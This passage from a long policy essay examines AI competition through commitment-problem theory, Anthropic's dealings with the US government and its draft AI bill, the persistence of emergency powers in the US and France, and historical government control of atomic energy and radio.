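A country would be in the declining side's position if a rival were about to build superintelligence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to this case and concludes that there is a significant risk of preemptive war before one state succeeds in building it. AI fits the theory well because most of what is at stake lies in the future, the shift in power could be fast, and no court can enforce a promise between great powers.

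Nuclear weapons are a reason for doubt, since a nuclear war might well destroy more than 76% of what the two sides are fighting over. Sabotaging a rival's data centers would destroy much less, so under the theory sabotage looks likelier than invasion, although the target might escalate.

Better information could help, but it might also make matters worse. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, political scientists whose work the same blog discusses, argue that most large shifts in power come from deliberate military investment. If rivals can see the investment, they can deter it by threatening to attack. But if a state might be investing in secret, its rival may attack on suspicion. Unreleased AI models are easy to hide, so their argument supports inspections.

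Inspections work less well if they reveal that a rival is about to pull far ahead and does not intend to stop. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted. Governments would therefore need a way to limit the shift in power as well as observe it.

### A government facing a developer

The commitment problem should be milder inside one country, where courts and police can enforce a bargain. It returns if officials believe that a developer will become too powerful for them to control. They then have a reason to act early and harshly on weak evidence, even if a negotiated arrangement would be better for both sides. This probably doesn't explain the June order against Anthropic, which officials justified by citing a particular jailbreak, without mentioning the company's future power.

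The June order also illustrates Leventoğlu and Slantchev's objection. The order lasted 18 days and left Anthropic with the same staff, chips and model weights, so it did little to change how fast the company's power was growing. To stop that growth, officials would have to go much further, for instance by seizing the weights or cutting off the chips.

Developers have their own commitment problem with the government. Giving officials early access to models, admitting evaluators into the company or handing over copies of the weights is like ceding strategic territory, because it weakens the company's position when officials ask for something else. Since Commerce reserved the right to reimpose its order, Anthropic has to rely on officials' goodwill. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal would let the government make a promise that a court could enforce. However, the people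 best placed to write that statute usually have something to gain from its terms.

### Whether drafters favor themselves

The social theorist Jon Elster studied this question mainly through historical cases, especially the constitutional conventions in Philadelphia in 1787 and Paris from 1789 to 1791. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), he distinguishes three kinds of self-interest. Drafters may want to benefit personally, to help their party or region, or to strengthen the institution they sit in.

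Group interest is the easiest to see. Parties that expect to stay small tend to favor proportional representation, while large parties prefer rules that reward the winner. In Philadelphia, delegates from small states fought for equal representation and got it in the Senate. Institutional interest worried Elster more, because a legislature that writes a constitution can give itself a large role in it. He concluded that specially elected assemblies should write constitutions and ordinary legislatures should not have a central part in drafting or ratifying them.

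Elster also thought that drafters should do some of their work in private committees and some in public debates. An audience makes people justify their demands by appealing to the common good, but also makes it embarrassing for them to change their minds. In private, they bargain more flexibly but are more openly selfish.

These cases cannot show how common self-dealing is. Motives are also hard to observe. A delegate from a small state who says that equal representation protects liberty may sincerely believe it.

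In *Does the Process of Constitution-Making Matter?* (2009), Tom Ginsburg, Zachary Elkins and Justin Blount reviewed earlier research and found much more speculation than evidence. They also ran some first tests on a large historical collection of national constitutions. If institutional self-interest strongly shapes drafting, legislatures should give themselves more power in the constitutions they write than special assemblies give them, but the researchers found little support for this prediction.

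That result counts against a simple version of Elster's theory, but it doesn't show that drafters are impartial. Historians don't know enough about who drafted many constitutions, and the official drafters may have taken instructions from a president or a ruling party. Countries also don't choose their drafting procedures at random. A president might let the legislature write the constitution because the legislature is weak, which could hide any advantage it gained from drafting.

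### Why the powerful sometimes accept checks

In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), Ginsburg argues that politicians who control the drafting will create a strong court, even though it can overrule them, if they might lose the next election and want protection from whoever wins it. This explanation is known as the *insurance theory*.

Suppose that unchecked power is worth 10 to the party that holds it and −10 to the party that doesn't, while with checks the values are 6 and −2. A party with an even chance of winning expects 0 without checks and 2 with them, so it should want them. Checks remain the better choice until the party's chance of winning exceeds two-thirds, so even a modest favorite should accept limits on an office it will probably hold.

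Ginsburg compared three Asian democracies. In Taiwan, where one party dominated, the constitutional court began with limited powers. In South Korea, rivals who could not tell who would win negotiated the 1987 constitution, which created a stronger court. Mongolia, where the former communist party was strong but faced real opposition, fell in between. Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg later tested the idea on 204 countries from 1781 to 2011. They found that electoral competition helped predict when a country would give courts the power to strike down laws, but federalism and the example of other countries did not.

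The larger study is better evidence than the three cases, which could fit the theory by chance, but it mostly measures what constitutions provide. A court may have strong powers on paper and never dare to use them against a government. Countries with close elections may also differ from others in other ways that make strong courts more likely.

Insurance is useful to a party only if it expects the winner to respect the court and hopes to return to office. A party that expects to lose permanently is more like the declining state in Fearon's theory, and may prefer to act while it still has power. Rapid progress in AI could put an ordinary political party in this position if it came to think that its rival would use AI to stay in office. Drafters should therefore try to settle the rules while the winner is still unclear.

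### The July employee letter

On July 28, 2026, a group of people inside the AI companies made roughly this argument about timing in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 on August 2. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs a rival company.

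Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as facing a *prisoner's dilemma*: they would all be better off if they all slowed down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. This differs from a commitment problem caused by shifting power because it can arise even when the companies' relative strength never changes. But the two problems reinforce each other, since a company that slows down alone also becomes weaker in later negotiations. An outside enforcer and a reliable way to check what every company is doing help with both.

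Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that unless companies and governments lay the groundwork in advance, they will fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. That seems right, and the June export order is an example of a worse method. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

The statement was fairly easy to sign because it asked only for the ability to slow down, so people could support it whether or not they thought a slowdown was needed. The signatures are good evidence that employees were worried and that executives were willing to discuss limits, but weaker evidence that any company would accept a limit that cost it a lot.

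### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's plan

Anthropic soon had a chance to show what limits it would accept. On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing to legislators. On November 30, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The bill and the principles differ a good deal, as *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Hashim, Bot Mutiny, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) show.

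| | Anthropic's draft, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Evaluators who certify themselves and whom developers may pay | Government agencies, or organizations they license |
| When the government can block a model | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, from a few listed causes | An unacceptable risk to the public |
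| Who decides | A federal court, without deferring to the Commerce Department | The government, through a well-defined administrative process |
| What a block can cover | Release or use | Release, internal use and training |

The other principles call for risk assessments whenever a company starts training a frontier model or deploys one internally, embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, and limits on how fast the whole industry advances. One possible speed limit is a waiting period before a much more capable model can help build its successors. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the suggested wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait.

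Amodei still opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He wants to combine the domestic rules with stricter controls on chip exports to China. He also argues against relying entirely on companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that breaks ranks can endanger the public.

Very few people liked the October draft. Hashim reports that it required the court to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not how the public might suffer without one. Under the draft, Commerce could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, said it made him "viscerally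 angry". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised changes.

Hashim attributes the draft to a company that wanted protection after a capricious government had targeted it. That is probably only part of the explanation. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei had called for safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" in an essay published days before the June order. The Pentagon had already excluded Claude, so he had some reason for concern. But he also said in the essay that the government should be able to block dangerous models.

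Elster faced the same difficulty with the delegates from small states. Anthropic has an obvious interest in making the government prove its case in court, but the June order showed that this protection also has public value. The specific terms reveal more than the general aim. Fair procedure does not require auditors to certify themselves or courts to consider only one side's losses, and those provisions made life easier for developers without making the government's decisions any less arbitrary.

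### The charge of regulatory capture

*Regulatory capture* means that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, often to keep competitors out. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, makes this accusation against Amodei's November plan. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the rules would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

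A fixed testing cost burdens small companies more than large ones. If mandatory testing cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion and 40% of the revenue of one earning $50 million. But a rule that covers only frontier developers would not apply to the smaller company, so this objection to mandatory testing depends on which companies legislators choose to cover.

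Sacks made a better version of this argument in October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his complaint that the Anthropic draft treated any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model, and would eventually catch much smaller companies. If the computing power used to train the newest models keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, in three years they will use 64 to 125 times as much as today's. By then, startups could easily cross a threshold set at today's frontier. Congress could raise the threshold over time, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon when it was new still can after others have overtaken it.

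The plan's effects on competition are also more mixed than the word "capture" suggests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race whose pace Amodei wants to regulate, and that it is preparing to go public. Industry-wide limits on the rate of progress would make the leader harder to overtake, but a waiting period would hurt the leader because it applies mainly to whoever has just built a much better model. The best open model has recently been two to three months behind the frontier, so a wait of 60 to 90 days could erase much of that lead.

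Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on official approval. Liability leaves less room for regulatory capture because courts decide after the harm and no developer needs a license. Liability may be enough for ordinary accidents, but it is a poor deterrent to a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, since the company can't pay more than it has.

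The accusation of regulatory capture therefore fits the October draft better than the November plan. Anthropic's critics complained that the draft was too weak, while Sacks thought it covered too many companies. Both could be right, because a large developer benefits from rules that it can easily meet but that are expensive for its smaller competitors.

### Whether only developers know enough

People often defend letting companies help write the rules by saying that nobody else knows enough to do it. This is partly true, because developers hold most of the data on their models, and a legislator who has never seen a training run could easily write a rule that makes no sense. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that, according to Amodei, some congressional offices had asked Anthropic for legislative language. He also said that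 he had not read the text his team wrote and that the team had gone beyond its task.

Legislators can learn what a company knows without letting it write the law. They can demand documents, question engineers under oath, and hire former employees. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, tells Stanton that the country needs AI expertise "that is not owned by AI companies". The government's testing body, formerly CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), already has some of this expertise, as do independent evaluators.

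The defense is also weak for most of what people disliked in Anthropic's draft. People need technical knowledge to design a test for hacking ability, but not to decide whether a court should defer to an agency, whether a federal law should override state laws, or who should pay an auditor. Congress could sensibly decide those questions itself and ask developers to comment on the tests.

### The midterms and the next drafters

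The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers of Congress. WilmerHale's count, which is missing a few races, puts them ahead 256 to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate. From January, Democrats will chair the committees that write bills and decide which ones get a hearing. WilmerHale expects them to use subpoenas to examine how agencies have handled AI and how companies test their models before release. That should make Congress less dependent on what developers choose to tell it.

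However, Cohen expects the administration to veto anything Democrats pass, and they can't override a veto alone. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so by WilmerHale's numbers Democrats would need about 34 House Republicans and 12 Republican senators. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, is more hopeful than Cohen and tells Stanton that Republicans have "seen the consequences of their inaction" and may cooperate.

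The insurance theory gives some support to Parthasarathy's view. The next president will take office in January 2029 and could inherit the power to stop a model by letter. Republicans who trust this administration with that power may not trust a Democratic one, and after their heavy losses in November they should take the possibility of one seriously. Democrats distrust the people who hold it now and cannot be sure of winning in 2028. Both parties therefore have a reason to want published standards, deadlines and appeals.

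The president has much less reason to agree. The Constitution bars him from another term, so checks would limit him immediately and protect only his successors' opponents. Republicans in Congress can expect to stay in politics longer, so they are more likely to support a compromise. Their incentive may not last, because if by the summer of 2028 one party looks certain to win, its members will have less need for insurance against losing, and the other party will have less to offer them in exchange.

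## What happens to emergency powers after the emergency

The next US president will inherit several dozen national emergencies that earlier presidents declared, the oldest in 1979. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the American government grew through the world wars, the Great Depression and other crises, the economist Robert Higgs argued that the powers a government gains in a crisis shrink afterwards, but not to their earlier level. He called this the *ratchet effect*.

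Some emergency measures outlast the emergency. For example, the US federal government ended rationing and most price controls within about two years of the end of the Second World War, but it still collects income tax directly from people's pay, a practice it adopted in 1943.

Strictly, the ratchet should be measured against the powers a government would have had without the crisis. Suppose its powers are at 10 before the crisis, rise to 20 during it and then fall to 13. If they would have grown to 11 anyway, the crisis added 2, not 3. Nobody can observe that 11, so any estimate of the ratchet depends partly on guesswork.

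Several mechanisms could keep emergency powers from returning fully to their pre-crisis level. Governments set up new offices in a crisis, and their staff have budgets and careers to protect. Companies that sell to those offices, or that the new rules shield from competitors, lobby to keep the offices and rules in place. The people who would gain from repeal are usually scattered, and each would gain only a little.

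Governments can also reuse emergency powers in later emergencies. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt closed the country's banks using the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress had passed in 1917 for the First World War. Higgs also stressed that people who live with a power for several years come to see it as normal.

Finally, officials risk more blame for lifting a measure too soon than for keeping it too long. Suppose an official expects 100 units of blame if an attack follows the end of a measure, and 1 unit for keeping an unneeded measure. Ending the measure then carries less expected blame only if the chance of an attack is below 1%, even if the measure would do nothing to prevent the attack.

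### Recovery after 850 emergencies

Higgs studied a few very large crises in one country. *Returning to the Status Quo Ante* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024) is a broader test, covering 850 emergencies around the world. It examines how long after each one the country took to regain its earlier quality of institutions and protection of civil liberties.

Researchers found that a "fair share" of countries recovered very quickly. Others took a long time, and some may never have recovered. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more additional power during an emergency.

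*This time is different* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) describes an index of emergency powers for comparing constitutions. Half of the index measures how easily a government can declare an emergency, based on who declares it, who must approve it and how many kinds of event justify it. The other half measures the powers the executive gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending basic rights, seizing property or censoring the media. Scores run from 0 to 1, where 1 means practically dictatorial powers.

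Changes made under emergency powers can outlast the emergency, as they did in Turkey. After a failed coup in July 2016, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan declared a state of emergency. As Bjørnskov and Voigt recount in *State of Emergency*, he detained thousands of people without trial, dismissed more than 100,000 public employees and changed the constitution to give the president more power. The emergency formally ended in 2018, but the constitutional changes remained.

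The result for all 850 emergencies counts against the idea that governments always keep the powers they gain. It fits a weaker version of the ratchet, in which the terms of the original grant affect how much is restored afterwards. But the link may not be causal. Countries that write sweeping emergency powers into their constitutions may already have weaker courts and parties, which would slow recovery whatever the constitution said. The baseline is also a problem, because a government that restricted the press before an emergency has less to restore after it.

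*Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If the usual risk in a given year were 4%, a 75% increase would raise it to 7%, so most emergencies would still pass without democratic decline. Crises serious enough to justify a state of emergency may also damage democracy directly, so it is hard to know how much of the increase comes from the emergency powers.

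There is poor evidence that strong emergency powers save lives, a benefit that defenders could argue justifies some lasting harm. In earlier work that they review in the 2021 paper, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that more people died in natural disasters where the constitution gave the executive more emergency power, after allowing for the type of disaster and the number of people it affected. Countries that declared emergencies after terrorist attacks were also more likely to suffer further attacks. This doesn't show that emergencies cause terrorism, because governments may declare them when they expect more attacks, but neither finding suggests that extra power reliably makes people safer.

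### When governments break their own emergency rules

Constitutional limits help only if governments obey them. In *State of Emergency*, Bjørnskov and Voigt call an emergency unconstitutional if the government breaks the rules for declaring it, exceeds its emergency powers or continues past the maximum term. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) applied this test to 853 declarations and found that 115, or 13%, were unconstitutional.

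Autocratic governments were more likely than democratic ones to break the rules. Bjørnskov and colleagues also found unlawful emergencies to be more common after political turmoil than after natural disasters. This makes sense, since a government facing a revolt has opponents it would like to silence and more of an excuse to do so than it would have after an earthquake.

They also found that emergencies were more likely to be unlawful where a second chamber of the legislature had to approve them, which is awkward for people who want more checks. This may be because an extra vote slows the lawful route, so a government in a hurry is more tempted to skip it. A check that takes weeks may therefore protect less than one that a legislature can complete in a day or two.

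By May 10, 2020, 99 governments, about half the world's total, had declared emergencies over Covid-19. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that, contrary to the usual pattern, unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies. The risk was also higher in countries with better rule of law and in those with more permissive emergency provisions.

Countries with better rule of law broke their own rules more often, perhaps partly because their rules are stricter or because independent courts expose more violations. Spain's Constitutional Court, for example, ruled in July 2021 that the government had declared the wrong kind of emergency for its first lockdown. The finding is still a warning that governments with a good record can exceed their powers when a threat is new and frightening.

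### Yearly renewal in the United States

The American system relies on a time limit. In 1973, according to the journalist Becky Little, a Senate committee found that four emergencies were still in force, including Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four and set rules for new ones.

Under the National Emergencies Act, the president declares an emergency in a proclamation sent to Congress and names the laws that officials will use. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026) explains that the emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. The notice can be a few sentences long, and Congress does not have to vote on it.

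Congress could originally end an emergency by a majority vote in each chamber, without the president's signature. In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, that Congress cannot overrule the executive by such a resolution and must send the president a bill to sign or veto. Ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes two-thirds of both chambers, as Diamond (2026) notes in *One Emergency After Another*, so 34 senators can keep one in force.

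In 2019, majorities in both chambers of Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency at the southern border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House voted 248 to 181 to override him, well short of the two-thirds required.

*Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list kept by the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, covers 91 declarations through late June 2026. Of these, 47 were clearly in force, and 24 of the 47 were more than ten years old.

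| Age in late June 2026 | Emergencies in force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years or more | 12 | Iranian government property (1979) |
| 10 to 20 years | 12 | Foreign hacking (2015) |
| 5 to 10 years | 10 | Communications technology (2019) |
| Under 5 years | 13 | Energy (2025) |

Another seven have an unclear status, mostly because the list shows no renewal for them. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives a total of 48. Fortune (2019) reported 31 in January 2019, so the number has grown by about half in seven and a half years.

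The other 37 emergencies are over. Presidents ended 31 of them, and five appear to have lapsed because nobody renewed them. Congress ended only one, the Covid-19 emergency, through a resolution that President Biden signed in April 2023.

Presidents sometimes give up emergency powers quickly. George W. Bush ended an emergency over Hurricane Katrina in less than two months. But this seems to have become rarer. Of the 29 emergencies presidents declared before 2001, 12 lasted at least ten years, compared with 22 of the 27 declared from 2001 to 2015. These counts somewhat overstate the change, because a few of the early emergencies ended only when a president replaced them with broader ones. In 1994, for instance, President Clinton replaced an emergency over chemical and biological weapons with one covering all weapons of mass destruction, which is still in force.

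Renewal can also become a formality. In 2014, President Obama cancelled the main provisions of an emergency protecting Iraqi funds but left the emergency itself in place, and Trump renewed it again in May 2026. One of the emergencies over Iran technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because officials had dated the previous renewal too early. Trump issued a new notice in March, and the emergency continued.

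Courts limit how presidents use emergency powers more readily than they question whether an emergency exists. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under IEEPA, the 1977 law on foreign economic threats. Trump withdrew the tariffs, but in March he renewed the underlying emergency over the trade deficit. Diamond points out that judges often treat the declaration itself as a political question. A declaration also gives the president access to nearly 100 legal provisions that set no meaningful conditions of their own.

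These figures are still weaker evidence for the ratchet than they appear. Most of the 47 emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments, criminals or armed groups, and Diamond describes emergencies under IEEPA as a routine tool of foreign policy. Many members of Congress probably want most of these sanctions to continue. A long-running emergency that blocks the property of Belarusian officials is not evidence that Americans have lost their freedoms.

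One-year limits have achieved little when the person who holds the power can renew it alone. *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (Zhang, 2026) reports a recent example. Trump also extended his energy emergency in January without further explanation.

### Export controls and Executive Order 13222

The emergency most relevant to AI began because a law expired. The Export Administration Act of 1979 gave the government its main powers over exports of civilian technology with military uses, but it was temporary, and Congress let it lapse in August 2001. In Executive Order 13222, President Bush then declared the expiry an unusual and extraordinary threat to the United States and used IEEPA to keep the export regulations in force.

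Between 1983 and 2001, presidents had five times declared an emergency to keep export controls in force after the Export Administration Act lapsed. Those emergencies ended, usually after Congress temporarily revived the Act. After the Act lapsed again in 2001, Congress did not pass a lasting replacement until the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. For those 17 years, the ordinary regulation of a large part of American trade depended on an emergency that the president renewed every summer.

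The 2018 statute made the emergency mostly unnecessary, but Congress left three sections of the old Act in place and told officials to carry them out under IEEPA. These sections deal with sanctions, for example on companies that help spread missiles or chemical weapons. IEEPA requires a declared emergency, so the 2001 declaration has to continue, as Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2025) explains. A U.S. House of Representatives document, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2026), records another renewal this August.

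This case fits the ratchet effect only partly. Bush used the emergency to preserve controls that Congress had approved before, so it did not begin as an attempt to gain new power. While the old rules kept working, members of Congress had less reason to settle their disagreements about a new law. When they finally acted, they passed a broader law that made most of the stopgap powers permanent and added a section on emerging technologies, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June.

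### France after the Paris attacks

France also moved emergency powers into ordinary law, more quickly and with more effect on its own citizens. On November 13, 2015, terrorists killed 130 people in and around Paris. President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under a law France had passed in 1955, during the Algerian war. This allowed police to search homes without a judge's approval and the interior minister to confine people to their homes.

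The French parliament had to approve any extension beyond 12 days, a much stronger check than the American notice. This requirement made little difference at first, as the National Assembly approved the first extension by 551 votes to 6, and parliament extended the emergency five more times. Officials also used the powers for purposes that had little to do with the attacks. Within weeks, they placed two dozen climate activists under house arrest during the UN climate conference in Paris.

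On July 14, 2016, Hollande announced in a television interview that the emergency would end later that month. That evening a man drove a truck into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency for another six months. Politicians could see from this how risky it is to lift an emergency measure.

France's state of emergency ended on November 1, 2017, after almost two years, but only because parliament had just passed a counterterrorism law containing milder versions of its main powers. Officials can now set up security zones around events and close places of worship that promote terrorism. They can also order a suspect to stay within a town and report to the police, instead of confining them to a house. Police can still search homes to prevent terrorism but now need a judge's approval. These provisions were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament extended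 them and then made them permanent in July 2021.

This is close to what Higgs described. The state's powers fell from their peak, and the return of judges to home searches was a real improvement, but the state kept more power than it had before the attacks. It is harder to say how much of this is excessive, because France faced a serious terrorist threat for years and a government might reasonably have sought some of these powers without any emergency.

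Other European governments responded to the attacks in similar ways. *State of Emergency* quotes Amnesty International's description of "a profound shift in paradigm across Europe," with governments weakening judicial controls and expanding surveillance. Amnesty is a campaigning organization and was collecting examples of abuse, so its report is not evidence of how often governments showed restraint.

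### How far the evidence applies to AI

The cross-country studies all measure civil liberties, democracy or the quality of institutions, and none measures who can run, change or stop a technology. A government could keep the power to withdraw any AI model while its citizens voted, protested and published as freely as before, and the country would score as fully recovered on an index of civil liberties. The finding that many countries recover quickly therefore offers little reassurance about AI.

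The studies also mostly count declared emergencies, and a government may not need to declare one. Bjørnskov and Voigt found that governments with strong decree powers used them during the pandemic instead of declaring an emergency. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees without a state of emergency, and India imposed a nationwide lockdown without one. Commerce also issued the June order against Anthropic without a declared emergency, under an ordinary statute, so the order would not appear on the Brennan Center's list however long it had lasted.

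Another difference is that a jump in AI capability does not reverse. A country can try to restore what it had before once floodwater goes down, but after a capability jump, developers still know how to build the system and others soon learn. Officials who want to keep a power over AI can therefore truthfully say that the danger remains. This makes lasting powers more likely but also less suspicious, since some new oversight should be permanent. The better test is whether officials still need a particular power once legislators have passed a law for the same purpose.

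The closest American precedents are the emergencies about technology, and they have all lasted. They include the one declared in Executive Order 13222 and the 2019 emergency over communications technology, which Trump extended to the video app TikTok 15 months after declaring it. President Biden declared another in 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, advanced chips and quantum technology. Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (2026) shows that Trump renewed it in August.

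Biden's AI order of October 2023 used the 2015 emergency over foreign hacking as a basis for seeking reports from American cloud companies when foreigners trained large models on the companies' computers. The emergency has outlasted that order, so a later president could bring the requirement back without declaring a new emergency.

These are only four cases, and all involve foreign threats, where presidents meet the least resistance. A power to stop American companies from serving American customers would have richer and better organized opponents. Several large developers would gain from its repeal, whereas the losers in Higgs's account are scattered. But regulatory capture could give those developers a reason to support keeping the power.

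Recovery takes longer when the executive gains more power at the start, and this finding seems the most likely to carry over to AI emergencies. The reasons for it, such as officials' fear of blame and their interest in keeping useful powers, don't depend on the type of emergency. If it does carry over, the scope of the first AI emergency statute will matter more than promises to narrow it later.

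Even a complete record of government powers would cover only part of a reset, because developers can also gain advantages in a crisis. A developer can come out with better models, closer ties to officials, and customers who depend on it, and it can keep all of them without publishing a notice.

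## Who kept control after earlier jumps in technology

Histories of particular technologies show advantages like these better than cross-country data on emergencies do. In the United States, the Army took control of atomic energy, the Navy and the Post Office took over radio and telephones, security agencies tried to keep control of encryption, and biologists restricted their own work on recombinant DNA. The results ranged from a seven-month pause to a government monopoly on nuclear weapons that has lasted more than 80 years.

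### Atomic energy

German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938, and less than seven years later the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs. The US Army had run the Manhattan Project, which built the bombs, since August 1942. The Army acted under President Roosevelt's wartime authority and spent money that most members of Congress had approved without knowing its purpose. The project cost nearly $2 billion and employed almost 130,000 people at its peak. Companies such as DuPont operated the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium, but the government owned the plants and everything they produced.

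Wartime authority was a poor basis for running atomic energy in peacetime, so Congress had to decide who would control it. The War Department backed a bill that would have let military officers help run a new commission. Many Manhattan Project scientists lobbied against it, and Congress passed a rival bill from Senator Brien McMahon. President Truman signed it on August 1, 1946, and a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took charge at the start of 1947.

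The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the American nuclear program from the army to a civilian commission, but the government's control remained at least as tight as before. Only the government could own plutonium and enriched uranium, and it owned nearly all the plants that could make them. The Act also treated information about atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even someone with no connection to the government. The armed forces kept units that handled the weapons and gained custody of most of them during the 1950s.

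An attempt at international control failed in the same year. In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or manage all dangerous atomic activities. The authority would inspect every country and punish violators, and no government could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once this system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first. This was a commitment problem, since each government wanted the other to give up its advantage first. A UN commission approved the Baruch Plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement.

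The American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Spies had given the Soviets detailed American designs by the summer of 1945, but they spent much of the next four years finding uranium and building reactors and processing plants. The difficulty of making the bomb's nuclear material, rather than American secrecy, probably accounted for most of the delay.

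The US government loosened its domestic control over nuclear technology because of the prospect of nuclear electricity and concern that other countries would develop it first, not because of the Soviet bomb. A new Atomic Energy Act in 1954 let private companies build and own reactors under license, but they could not own the fuel until Congress changed the law in 1964.

The 1954 Act also gave the commission two conflicting jobs. It had to encourage the nuclear industry and regulate its safety, according to *Our History*, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Congress took 20 years to separate the two jobs. A 1974 law abolished the old commission and gave regulation to the new NRC, which opened in January 1975, while another agency took over research and weapons. The AI bills now before Congress risk a milder version of this problem, because they would put the regulator in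 the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business.

Private companies have owned civilian nuclear plants for decades, but the US government has never given up its control of weapons or its claimed right to keep nuclear information secret. In 1979 it persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, even though the writer had used public sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information, but the secrecy rule is still law.

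### Radio and telephones in the First World War

By 1917 ships depended on radio, and new transmitters were making it practical to send messages across oceans. The only important American company operating commercial radio was a subsidiary of the British Marconi company. Telephones are a weaker example of a technological jump because they had been around for 40 years, and the main change affecting them was the war.

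The Radio Act of 1912 let the president close or seize radio stations in wartime, and President Wilson used this power on April 6, 1917, the day the United States entered World War I. The Navy absorbed more than 50 commercial stations and closed the rest. Amateurs had to take down their antennas. The takeover had some technical benefits, because different companies held the patents needed to build a good radio, and the Navy protected manufacturers from lawsuits if they combined the patented technologies. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) covers these events, though it deals mainly with the telephone takeover.

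Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels had wanted a permanent government radio monopoly before the war began. In December 1916 he recommended that Congress buy every commercial station in the country within two years. Congress had not agreed when the war started, so the Navy used its own wartime budget to buy the stations of one American company and Marconi's coastal stations, and got another agency to buy the radio equipment on American merchant ships. Howeth (1963), in *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*, writes that officials did this "using wartime necessity as a reason".

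The purchases gave the Navy most of the coastal network but helped defeat Daniels in Congress. When he asked for a permanent monopoly in December 1918, a month after the armistice, Representative Edmonds of Pennsylvania accused him of buying an industry without Congress's consent. Large companies and amateur operators also opposed the plan, and Republicans, who mostly favored private industry, had just won both chambers. The committee unanimously shelved the bill on January 16, 1919. Private owners got their stations back on March 1, 1920, almost three years after the takeover.

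The Navy gave up much of its control but kept a limited commercial role. It owned most of the coastal stations, so in June 1920 Congress let it carry commercial messages for two years in places without adequate private service. Howeth records that Congress extended this permission in 1922 and again in 1925, then made it permanent in 1927.

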